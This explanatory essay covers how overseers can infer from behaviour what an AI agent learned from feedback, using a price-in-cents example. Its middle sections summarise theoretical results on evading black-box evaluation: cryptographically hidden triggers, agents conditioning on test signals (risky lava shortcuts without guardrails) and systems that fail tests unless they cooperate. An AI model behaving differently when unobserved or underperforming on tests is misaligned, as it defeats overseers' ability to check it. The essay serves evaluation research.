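# Verifying what an AI system has learned from feedback by observing its behaviour

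## What counts as learning from feedback, and where the lesson can be stored

Verifying what an AI system has learned from feedback means using its behaviour after a correction to work out what the correction changed. Suppose a shop has an AI agent that answers questions about its sales database. Someone asks what a lamp costs, and the agent finds the number 1999 in the price column and answers $1,999. The overseer (the person, team or automated checker that gives feedback to an AI system and judges what it has learned) replies that the column stores prices in integer cents, so the lamp costs $19.99. The overseer asks again, and the agent answers $19.99.

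The new answer is right, but that doesn't show that the agent will read the column correctly tomorrow, for another item, such as a chair, or in another shop's database. To work out what it does show, we need to know what parts such an agent has and which of them a correction can change.

### The parts of the system

The agent is built around a language model, a program that computes what text is likely to follow the text it is given. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a list of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the list, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

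The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers inside it, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the outputs the developer wants more likely. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so the conversation about the lamp did not change them.

The context, which is the text the model can see while it answers, does change from moment to moment. It may include the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and the results of database queries, up to some maximum length. When the agent answers a second time, the overseer's correction is part of the context and can shape the answer without any change in the weights.

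Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It assembles the context, carries out actions such as database queries, and in many products keeps files between conversations. The agent's external memory consists of notes, records and procedures that are stored outside the weights and later put back into the context. A saved note that the price column is in cents can help only if the harness finds it and adds it to the context at the right time.

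Feedback is any information the system receives about its work, such as a correction in words, an error message or a score from a checker. The amount of information matters here. If the overseer had only replied "wrong", the agent would have had to find the unit on its own. The actual reply contained both a rule and the finished answer, so the agent could have used the answer and ignored the rule.

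### What an experience can change

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of AI agents on chains of related work assignments, has one formula for all of these cases:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θₙ stands for the weights after n updates, and sₙ for whatever the system retains outside the weights. The experience eₙ is, in our case, the question, the wrong answer and the correction. Uₙ is whatever procedure turns the old state and the experience into a new state. If nobody trains the model, the right-hand side is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so the weights are unchanged and any learning must be stored in s.

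When describing a running agent, *Continual Learning Exam* also counts the current context as part of s. To track what lasts, it is better to split s into the context c and the external memory m, because m persists after the conversation ends and c does not. The external memory contains the lesson if the harness wrote it there. The weights also persist, but they contain the lesson only if someone has trained the model on the exchange. The boundary between c and m is a little blurred in practice, since a harness that summarises each conversation and loads the summary into the next one has turned part of c into m.

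How a lesson can be lost depends on where it is stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that improve through what they store, compares storage places by how long they hold an experience and how easily a person can inspect or delete it. Context takes effect at once, but it lasts only for the session, and models use it less well as it grows. External notes survive the session, and people can read, correct or delete them one at a time, but as the store grows, an old note may rank too low in search for the harness to retrieve it. Lessons in the weights need no retrieval and may extend beyond the case that produced them, but they are hard to locate and remove, and later training can overwrite them. The framework also includes the internal numerical states that a model computes while it reads, which engineers can save and reload. These states work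 only with the model that produced them, and people can hardly read them.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates four conditions that must hold in turn for a note to be useful. The record must survive in storage, the harness must retrieve it, the model must use it in its reasoning, and the work must improve as a result. In the shop, an overseer who opens the memory file and finds "price is in cents" has confirmed only that the record survived.

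### Six explanations of one right answer

At least six explanations fit the corrected answer about the lamp. The agent may have copied "$19.99" from the overseer's sentence without dividing anything by 100. It may have applied the rule, but only because the rule was still in its context. The harness may have saved a note. Somebody may have trained the model on the exchange, changing its weights. The model may already have learned from its training text that programmers commonly store money as whole cents, and the correction may have reminded it. The agent may also have deferred to the overseer, and would have accepted a false correction just as readily.

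These explanations part ways on the next task. Suppose it concerns a chair, for which the price column holds 4550.

| Explanation | Chair, same conversation | Chair, new conversation, notes kept | Chair, new conversation, notes erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the answer | Wrong: $4,550, or $19.99 again | Wrong | Wrong |
| Used the correction while visible | Right: $45.50 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Saved a note | Right | Right, if the harness retrieves the note and the model uses it | Wrong |
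| Changed weights | Right | Right | Right |
| Already knew, needed a reminder | Right | Right only if something in the new task acts as a reminder | The same |
| Deferred to the overseer | Right, while the overseer's statement is in view | Wrong | Wrong |

These are only tendencies, because chance affects every answer, and several explanations can fit the same result. If the agent gets the chair right in the same conversation but wrong in a new one, it may have used a correction it could still see, needed a reminder, or deferred. To test whether it needed a reminder, the overseer can tell a fresh copy of the agent only to "check the units", which contains no fact about the column. If the copy then gets the price right, the agent already had what it needed. To test for deference, the overseer can tell a fresh copy that a column holds cents when the database's own documentation says dollars.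 An agent that defers will report a hundredth of the true price.

Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, an agent that defers to its overseer may save the overseer's mistake as a note, which then remains after the conversation ends.

The scope of the lesson is also unclear, because the overseer's sentence is compatible with "this column holds cents", "all money columns in this database hold cents", and "check the unit of a money column before reporting it". Transfer, the use of a lesson on a new task that shares its structure but not its answer, is useful only if the agent has correctly identified where the lesson applies. An agent that now divides every price by 100, including prices in a column of whole dollars, has learned something from the feedback, but it leaves the shop worse off than if it had not learned it.

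### Performance is not learning

Psychologists had this problem with people and animals long before language models existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of several decades of experiments, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "performance" for what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it, and "learning" only for relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer to new situations. Either can improve without the other.

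Tolman and Honzik showed in 1930 that rats can learn a maze without reward, and that their behaviour may not show it until they are rewarded. They put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. The group that always found food at the end made the fewest errors, and the group that never found any made the most. The third group found no food until day 11, and up to then it did as badly as the group that was never rewarded. When the food appeared, its errors immediately fell to about the level of the group that was always rewarded.

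The opposite case, in which better performance during training is followed by worse performance later, is closer to the overseer's worry. In a 1968 study by Baker, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some of them with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards, but six weeks later they did worse than the unguided group and no better than people who had only watched. Shea and Morgan found a similar effect of practice order in 1979. Their participants practised three arm movements 18 times each, either one movement at a time or in an unpredictable mixture. Those who took one movement at a time were faster during practice, but the mixed group was faster overall after ten minutes and after ten days, and also did better on a new movement.

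People are poor judges of whether learning will last. In a 2011 survey that Soderstrom and Bjork report, about 93 per cent of students thought massed study was more effective than spaced study, although hundreds of experiments indicate the opposite. Teachers and learners tend to mistake good results during practice for lasting learning, and an overseer who watches an agent improve during a conversation is at risk of the same mistake.

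Psychologists test people after a delay because people forget gradually, but a model with fixed weights loses nothing by sitting idle for six weeks. To get the equivalent of Baker's delay, the overseer has to remove the correction from the context and the note from external memory before setting the task.

### What a system does and what it can do

The rats before day 11 also illustrate a gap between behaviour and capability. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) objects that AI testers treat scores as measurements of capability without defining the word. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a definition, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it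 "tried". Harding and Sharadin do not assume that a model has intentions. In their sense, a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. The fuller version of the definition requires a set of background conditions (a way of phrasing the question, a way of picking tokens) under which outputs directed at X reliably succeed across a range of questions.

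Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for "trying", in which the output should change when something that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. In the shop, the overseer could replace 1999 with 2999 in the database and see whether the answer moves to $29.99, then reword the question and see whether the answer stays the same. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The correct answer is no evidence of addition, because the model would also output 57 if 24 replaced 23. The copied price of the lamp is the same kind of case.

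They acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish between two capabilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, so half of the test cannot be applied. Behaviour alone also never fully settles which explanation of an output is best, so they recommend examining the model's internal computations as well.

Elicitation means bringing out a capability that a system already has, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the intended task instead of a different one, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. If a model succeeds after very little further training compared with its original training, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability.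 But they see only a difference of degree between adjusting an existing model and training a new one, so on their view there is no sharp line between eliciting an ability and teaching it.

One also has to specify whether the capability belongs to the model or to the agent built around it. Harding and Sharadin define the model as its weights and architecture and treat everything else, including prompts and the harness, as background conditions, though they call this choice largely conventional. They think it reasonable to count part of the surrounding software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. Under the narrower definition, if the agent in the shop has saved a note, the agent has learned the lesson but the model has not. The shop may not care as long as the agent can still use the note, but another business that installs the same model will not get the lesson.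 Outsiders cannot always tell whether the model or the agent has learned, since a commercial chatbot may add hidden instructions or fetch stored records without showing either.

### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

How much an overseer learns from one more answer depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the agent *can* read a column in cents, a success is strong evidence, provided that copying and luck are unlikely. Luck matters because even a program that picks every token at random, which Harding and Sharadin imagine, will now and then produce any given correct answer despite having hardly any capabilities. A failure is only weak evidence against the claim, because the agent may have misread a clumsy question, just as an expert on Ming vases may misjudge one in a badly lit room. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*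 (2024) lists as an open problem how to distinguish a model that lacks a capability from one that has it but fails because nobody invoked it correctly.

Suppose an agent with the capability gets the chair right 40 times in 100 under a clumsy prompt, and an agent without it does so once in 100. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the agent has the capability by 0.40/0.01, which is 40. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.6, so the overseer learns little from it.

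A few wrong answers can be strong evidence against the claim that the agent *does* read such columns correctly whenever they come up, but no finite run of right answers would prove it for every column. An agent that has learned to do this might be right 95 times in 100. One that has not might still be right 30 times in 100, because a comment in the database or an absurdly high price reveals the unit. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the agent has learned it by 0.95/0.30, a little over 3, while a wrong answer divides them by 14.

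The result of that calculation depends heavily on the figure of 30 in 100, which is the one an overseer is least likely to have. The overseer has to measure it by giving the same agent the same tasks with the correction and the note removed, because it can't be found by watching the corrected agent. This comparison is known as the reset baseline.

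## What a finite record of behaviour can prove

An overseer who has measured the reset baseline has two finite records of answers to compare. The claims the overseer wants to make, such as "it now reads price columns correctly" or "it can't do this without the note", also cover cases nobody has tried. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have studied how far a finite record can support such claims.

### Moore's theorem

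In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone. The machine has a finite number of internal states, which the experimenter cannot see. Each input produces an output and may change the state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, even one that uses several identical copies, there is another machine that would have given the same outputs in that experiment but would give different outputs in some further experiment.

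Two price converters show why a finite record of behaviour cannot by itself prove that a machine will keep working correctly. Machine A has one state and divides every stored price by 100. Machine B does the same but counts the prices and stops dividing after the thousandth. An overseer who feeds the same 1,000 prices to each machine gets identical records. The next price reveals the difference, but a third machine could stop dividing one price later. For every test of N prices, there is a machine with N + 1 states (one for each count from 0 to N) that passes the test and then goes wrong.

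This argument needs machines with more and more states, so it fails if the number of states is limited. Suppose the overseer knows that the machine has at most n states and wants to distinguish two candidate machines, which together have at most 2n states. The overseer can sort these states into groups that respond alike to any single input, then to any two inputs, then to any three. Once an extra input splits no group, no later input will, so every extra input before then must split at least one. There can be at most 2n groups, so any difference between the candidates shows up within 2n − 1 inputs. An overseer who can restart the machine and try every input sequence of that length therefore learns its behaviour completely. The number of sequences grows exponentially with n. With ten states and only two possible inputs, there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288.

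A language model with fixed weights and a limited context also has a finite number of states, but far too many to test. A context of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts. With ordinary software too, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can never be sure that a reconstructed model of the system is correct without a strong assumption, such as a bound on the number of states. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* and consider such assumptions typically unrealistic.

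Moore restricted his paper to "strictly deterministic" machines (quoted in Phillips, *Computability and Probabilistic machines*) and left machines with random elements for others. Language models usually pick their tokens partly by chance, so the overseer also has to reason about probabilities.

### What repeated failure rules out

Suppose an agent fails all of n attempts at a task. If its chance of success is p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value that survives, the 95% upper limit, solves

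(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. The exact solution is about 4.6% after 64 failures in 64 attempts, and about 1% after 300 in 300.

These limits are looser than a long run of failures suggests. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts would have about a 53% chance of failing all 64 (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). If a user then let the same agent try 300 times, the probability of at least one success, known as pass@k for k attempts, would be about 95%. The probability that p is below the 4.6% limit depends on how plausible the overseer found each value of p before the test, so it need not be 95%.

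The same formula applies to a perfect score. If the corrected agent reads 300 prices and gets every one right, its error rate on prices chosen in the same way could still be about 1%.

Independence is often the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the 64 attempts consist of eight attempts at each of eight problems, and the agent either can or can't do a given problem. The repeats then add no information, so the overseer has only eight independent observations, and the upper limit is 31%. The limit also applies only to the prompt, tools and settings tested, and a better prompt might give a very different rate.

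Some applications require failure rates too low for any test of this kind to demonstrate. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. An operator would need about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure to support that figure by testing alone. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need more than three years.

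### Rare conditions

A fault may appear only under a condition that seldom occurs. If it appears once in 10,000 uses, the chance that at least one of 1,000 random tests shows it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. The overseer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. Meanwhile, a business that answers a million questions a day would produce the fault about 100 times daily. For a condition ten times as common, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that the first occurrence takes 1,000 tests on average, that 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of seeing one, and that 4,606 give a 99% chance.

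All these figures assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the correction about cents has taught the agent to divide every stored price by 100. The yen has no smaller unit in everyday use, so a database may well store 1,500 yen as 1500, and the agent would report 15 yen. If yen prices make up one in 10,000 of the overseer's test questions, a test of 1,000 questions will probably miss the fault, although a shop in Osaka would encounter it almost every time it asked for a price.

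### Lower bounds for testing from outside

Srivastava states this mismatch as a theorem in one of three preprints from 2026 on the formal limits of what evaluators can learn from behaviour. Each preprint has a single author, and none names a journal or conference that has reviewed it, so their proofs need more checking than published ones.

Srivastava compares two systems that behave identically except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test questions and at least a share δ of real use. L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator draws m test questions at random, sees only the answers, and has to estimate the average loss in real use. The proof has four steps:

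1. A single test question can distinguish the systems only if it is a trigger, which happens with probability at most ε.
2. All m questions miss the triggers with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that case the two records look the same.
3. In real use, the average losses of the two systems differ by at least δL.
4. An estimate that lands on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half that difference, and when the records look the same the evaluator can only guess the side.

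Together these steps show that, for at least one of the two systems, the expected error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

For the shop in Osaka, with ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.9, L = 1 and m = 1,000, the bound is about 0.20. Whatever formula the overseer uses to predict the agent's error rate in Osaka from those 1,000 answers, it will be off by at least 20 percentage points on average, either for the agent with the fault or for one without it. The proof is elementary and holds up when checked. It assumes that the overseer knows nothing about real use, so the overseer can't correct for the number of yen prices.

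That evaluator is passive. An adaptive evaluator chooses each question in the light of earlier answers, and an overseer who thought of foreign currencies could expose the yen fault with one question. To get a bound that survives such choices, Srivastava scatters the triggers across all possible inputs by a random rule, so that every new question, however cleverly chosen, hits a trigger with probability ε. The chance that any of m questions hits one is then at most mε, and if none does, the records are again the same. But scattered triggers are also just as rare in real use, on average, as they are in the test. The two systems now differ in average loss by only εL, and the bound shrinks to

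(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers it is about 0.00002. An adaptive evaluator may fail to notice a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it to miss a common one. The proof also requires that the m questions cover only a negligible part of real use, a condition missing from the theorem. If users only ever ask ten questions, an evaluator can ask all ten and has nothing left to estimate.

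Srivastava needs cryptography to construct a system whose triggers are rare in testing but common in use, even if the evaluator adapts its questions to earlier answers. The system behaves differently only on inputs that pass a secret mathematical check, and the environment where it is used has the key for producing them. An evaluator with realistic computing power but no key will practically never find such an input. The proof assumes that suitable one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved, and it fails if the evaluator can run the function inside the check. It shows that a system could in principle hide a behaviour from every practical test of its answers, but not that training produces such systems. In the paper's abstract, Srivastava concludes that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk when few triggers are expected in the test. If the evaluator can choose the questions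 and the risk is large, that conclusion depends on the cryptographic assumptions.

### Two systems with one record

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies identification rather than estimation. He asks whether a test can single out the rule that governs a system's behaviour, including its behaviour outside the test. His theorem assumes that the test covers a finite set of interaction histories, that some candidate rules depend on a signal correlated with being tested, and that two rules produce the same behaviour on every history in the test but different behaviour elsewhere.

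The proof starts from the probability of each possible test record, which is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's moves, averaged over the signal. The evaluator follows the same protocol for both systems, and by the third assumption the systems' moves have the same probabilities too. The two rules therefore give every record the same probability, so no analysis of the records can distinguish the rules.

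The result follows almost entirely from the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro adds to Moore an explicit treatment of chance and of signals that reveal that the system is being tested. Whether the theorem matters for a given system depends on whether the system could realistically have learned either rule in such a pair. A model flexible enough to learn "divide by 100" or "divide by 100 unless the currency is yen" clearly could. The system need not be acting strategically. Santos-Grueiro applies the theorem equally to systems that have merely come to depend on some regular feature of the tests.

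He illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the test layouts, the bridge always has visible guardrails, while in "deployment" it has them only half the time. One agent avoids the lava regardless. Another takes the safe route when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. By the arithmetic above, 100,000 episodes are enough to measure a failure rate very precisely, but only for bridges with guardrails.

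Santos-Grueiro also derives a more encouraging result, a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and real use. Let I be the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the system's input carries about which setting it is in. Then the probability of any given action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, and if the inputs reveal nothing, there is no difference on average.

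### What the evaluator can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyses another limit, the evaluator's own ability to tell inputs apart. Every evaluator and every system under test divides the possible inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart. Mahran calls this division a partition. He derives two results by assuming that a reply depends only on the group into which the input falls, and that nothing carries over from one question to the next.

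A system that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and perhaps more, can ignore the extra ones and reply exactly as a system without them would. But a system that doesn't distinguish between two inputs must give the same reply to both. If no single reply is acceptable for both inputs, an evaluator who tries them will see the system fail at least one.

Mahran's worked example uses twenty solutions to a problem, with final answers from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answer. It tests a system by sending it a solution and accepting any reply with the same final answer. One system reads both the reasoning and the answer, another reads only the answer, and both reply with a valid solution that has the same final answer as the one sent. Their replies are identical in all twenty cases, so the judge can't discover that one of them reads the reasoning.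 A third system mistakes 8 for 3, so it gives the same reply to solutions ending in 3 and in 8, and the judge detects the error.

A second judge who reads the reasoning would help, because the first system could then show what it can do. But if that system kept replying as before, its behaviour would look the same as that of the system that never reads the reasoning. Mahran therefore concludes that passing a test shows a system can draw at least the distinctions the test requires, but failing doesn't show that it can't unless the system cooperates. By cooperating, he means passing whenever the distinctions it draws would allow it to.

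This is consistent with the 3/n limit, which is a ceiling on a different quantity. Three hundred failures limit how often the agent succeeds under the test conditions, whatever the reason. Mahran's ceiling would limit what the agent could do if it used everything it can distinguish. To establish that ceiling, the overseer also needs the premise that the agent was using everything it could distinguish during the test. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability includes the condition that a model "tries" for the same purpose.

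Four restrictions narrow the theory:

- It covers the ability to distinguish inputs, which a task requires but which does not guarantee success. A program that copies its input back passes the judge's test perfectly and may be able to do nothing else.
- The first result shows that a suitable way of replying exists. Whether a real system could compute it, or would ever use it, is a separate matter.
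- The floor is certain only if the evaluator tries every relevant input, and Mahran does not calculate how many inputs a partial search needs. If replies also involve chance, a system that confuses two inputs may pass on both by luck, with probability at most 1/4, or 4⁻ᵐ if the evaluator repeats each question m times.
- The theory excludes systems that carry anything from one question to the next. An agent that writes notes during the test falls outside it unless the overseer erases them between questions.

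The last restriction matters most for learning from feedback, because a lesson is something that carries over. The overseer can apply the theory to frozen copies of the agent taken before and after the correction, but not to the process that turned the first into the second.

### Assumptions that make testing informative

These results concern the worst case. The machine that counts to 1,000, the scattered triggers and the perfect imitator are constructed examples, and Srivastava says explicitly that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave in such ways. The results still show that an overseer needs some further assumption to draw a conclusion from observed behaviour, so the practical task is to find an assumption that is true of the case at hand.

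The most useful test questions are sampled at random from real use. If the overseer draws them from the questions the Osaka shop's customers ask, then ε equals δ and the passive bound becomes too weak to matter. The first question has a 90% chance of exposing the yen fault. The 3/n rule then limits the average error rate in use, however complicated the agent is inside. The sample need not match real use exactly. Srivastava notes that if the probability of any set of questions differs by at most τ between the sample and real use, the bias is at most τL. So 3,000 correct answers out of 3,000, with τ = 0.02, support the conclusion that the error rate is at most about 2.1%.

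Real use changes over time, so a sample of last month's questions may not resemble next month's. Sampling also measures average behaviour, so it can miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 uses, even if that error ruins a customer each time. But replaying real questions in a test removes most of the signals that could reveal the test to the agent, and by Santos-Grueiro's inequality that limits how differently the agent can behave in the test and in real use. This requires the whole context to match, including dates, tool outputs and earlier turns of the conversation.

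Bounded complexity also helps when the overseer cannot list every rule an agent could have learned but is willing to assume that one of 1,000 candidate rules describes it. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the agent on at least 1% of real uses. It matches the agent on all of n random uses with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that any such candidate remains is at most 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at about 990 uses, after which any remaining rule very probably agrees with the agent at least 99% of the time. The corrected lamp price has only six listed explanations, and a few well-chosen tasks can do much to distinguish them. But if the true explanation is not on the list, the tests may leave the overseer with a wrong one.

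Finding a fault takes far less testing than identifying a whole system. In black-box checking, a program builds a provisional model of a system from its responses and searches that model for inputs that would break a written requirement. It then tries those inputs on the system itself. If the system doesn't break the requirement, the model is wrong and the program corrects it. Pellen and colleagues evaluated this method on 77 simulated systems, whose behaviour earlier work had reconstructed from real network software and controllers. Where the program could learn the full model, it found violations with 3.4% of the queries it would have needed if it had checked only the finished model. In one hard set of industrial benchmarks, it found 94% of the violations, even where it could not learn the full model. These systems were deterministic and had short lists of possible inputs and precise requirements,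 none of which holds for an open-ended conversation. Still, an overseer who suspects that the agent divides yen by 100 can check this without knowing everything else about the agent.

Finally, an overseer with internal access can measure how often a condition arises in use without anyone having to grade the answers. Suppose a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal states) fires on 90% of yen questions and 10% of others. If it fires on 82% of the questions in Osaka, the share of yen questions there is (0.82 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 90%. Srivastava uses this correction, which is valid, but also proposes a second one, for the error rates on the two kinds of question, that is not valid in general. Suppose that one question in ten is about yen, and that an agent gets every yen price wrong and every other price right. With the same probe, the second correction would put the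 agent's error rate on yen prices at only 56%. The preprint's theorem on how many samples suffice relies on that second correction. Mahran also points out that when a probe gives the same reading for two internal states, the model may still distinguish them.

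## Correcting a model within a conversation

The easiest way to test a correction is to let the agent try again in the same conversation. This is called in-context correction, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The overseer in the shop spoiled the test by stating the lamp's price, which the agent could copy. Researchers avoid this by taking feedback from a source that has the answer but does not reveal it.

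### Hints that leave out the answer

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as a student and another as its teacher. The student answers a problem, and an automatic checker marks the answer. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the conversation and the reference solution (or, for programming problems, the results of hidden tests) and writes a hint, under instructions not to reveal the answer. The student then tries again with its earlier attempts and all the hints in its context. This continues until the student succeeds or runs out of turns. Both can be copies of the same model, because the teacher's only advantage is that it sees the solution or test results.

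The team tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, on graduate-level applied mathematics (HardMath2), abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI), programming contests (Codeforces) and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Extra Hard). For each turn, they plotted the percentage of problems solved so far. After several turns of hints, every model still had a lot of room for improvement. GPT-5 generally gained more from the hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on HardMath2, where their first answers were almost equally accurate. Models that are equally good at a kind of problem can therefore differ in how well they use hints about it.

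Klissarov and colleagues checked for leaked answers by searching each of the teacher's hints for the solution and having a language model judge whether the hint revealed it. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average, far too few to explain the differences between models. Students are therefore unlikely to have copied the final answer, but a hint can leave them little to work out even if it doesn't contain the answer. "Divide the stored number by 100" doesn't include $19.99, yet any agent that can divide will get the lamp's price right after reading it. In one dialogue from the paper, the teacher identifies the term that makes the student's equation wrong and describes the correction that would cancel it. Success after a hint like that is evidence of much less ability than success after "check your second step".

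The team also trained models on such dialogues using reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. They rewarded the student only if it reached the right answer within the allowed turns. After training on mathematics alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. With a teacher's help on three kinds of problem outside mathematics, its average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, whereas ordinary training on single answers made no difference. About two thirds of that gain came from linguistic puzzles, where accuracy rose from 42% to 56%. On ten other multi-turn tasks without a teacher, such as mazes and word games, the average rose by nearly 5 points, although the model got slightly worse at editing code.

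Responding to correction is thus partly a separate skill, which training can improve. If one agent in the shop improves after a hint and another doesn't, the second may know just as much about databases but be worse at using hints. In one of the published dialogues, the untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong formula three times despite two detailed hints, the last time with no visible reasoning.

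### When a good hint doesn't help

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models fall short of using all the feedback they get. A solver had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong, with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and two kinds of artificial multiplication problem.

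Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues set a target by estimating the accuracy a solver would reach if it took in all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the models had to multiply ordinary-looking numbers by the rules of base 16, none got more than 20% right after ten rounds.

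Better feedback helped. With detailed explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But the models made surprisingly poor use of this simpler feedback. On a question with four options, a solver that eliminated each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt at the latest. But the solvers often returned to the same one or two options.

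To find out why some problems remained unsolved, Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the two Claude solvers' failures on four of the tasks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver failed to incorporate it. Most of the rest involved faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The 100% figure comes partly from AIME, which has only 30 problems and therefore few failures to classify.

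Despite its name, the "resistance" category also includes solvers that tried to follow the advice but couldn't. Klissarov and colleagues give an example in which the untrained model acknowledges a hint, works through the equation again and reaches the same solution as before. An overseer who sees only the repeated answer can't tell whether the agent ignored the hint, misunderstood it or lacked the skill to act on it.

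Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause but did not find it. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers were no harder to correct, and errors on familiar subjects were no harder to correct than errors on obscure ones. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The team then had the solver generate 25 answers, discarded those it had already given and picked one of the rest at random. This improved accuracy somewhat, but it stayed below the target. Some of the failures were therefore partly due to repetition, since the solver could produce the right answer once its earlier answers were excluded.

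### Repeating the mistake that was just corrected

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied this repetition in small models that call software tools. When a call fails, the harness usually adds the call and the error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan measured how likely six models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, were to write the failed call before and after it and the error message were added. The calls came from a simulated office with twelve tools and contained typical mistakes, such as a missing argument. Every model was tested on the same calls, so differences between models could not come from differences in their mistakes.

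The record made the failed call more likely, raising its log-probability by 17.38 nats (natural-log units) on average. This multiplies the probability by e¹⁷·³⁸, or about 35 million. The factor is so large because a call has many tokens, and any particular string of that length is extremely unlikely to begin with. The increase per token was about 1.03 nats, a factor of 2.8.

Gumaan also checked what the models would have written if they always chose the most likely token. On average, they would have written the exact failed call on 19% of items after the failure, compared with 0% before it. The rate varied widely between models. The two smallest would have repeated 43% and 41% of the calls, the largest 27%, another 3%, and the remaining two none.

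A model might repeat a call because it doesn't understand the error message or because it copies text from its context. To separate these, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledges the call without indicating whether it worked. Let p₀ be the probability of the call before the attempt, pₙ its probability after the neutral reply, and pₑ its probability after the real error message. Then

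ln(pₑ/p₀) = ln(pₙ/p₀) + ln(pₑ/pₙ)

The term ln(pₙ/p₀) measures the effect of having the call in the context. The term ln(pₑ/pₙ) measures what the error message adds, and it should be strongly negative if the model heeds the message. In the simulated office, the first term averaged about 14.5 nats and the second about 2.8. Copying accounted for 83% of the increase, and the error message also made the call more likely, by a smaller amount, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In another experiment, where three of the models repaired Python programs, the error message made the faulty program a little less likely, but copying had an effect many times larger in the opposite direction.

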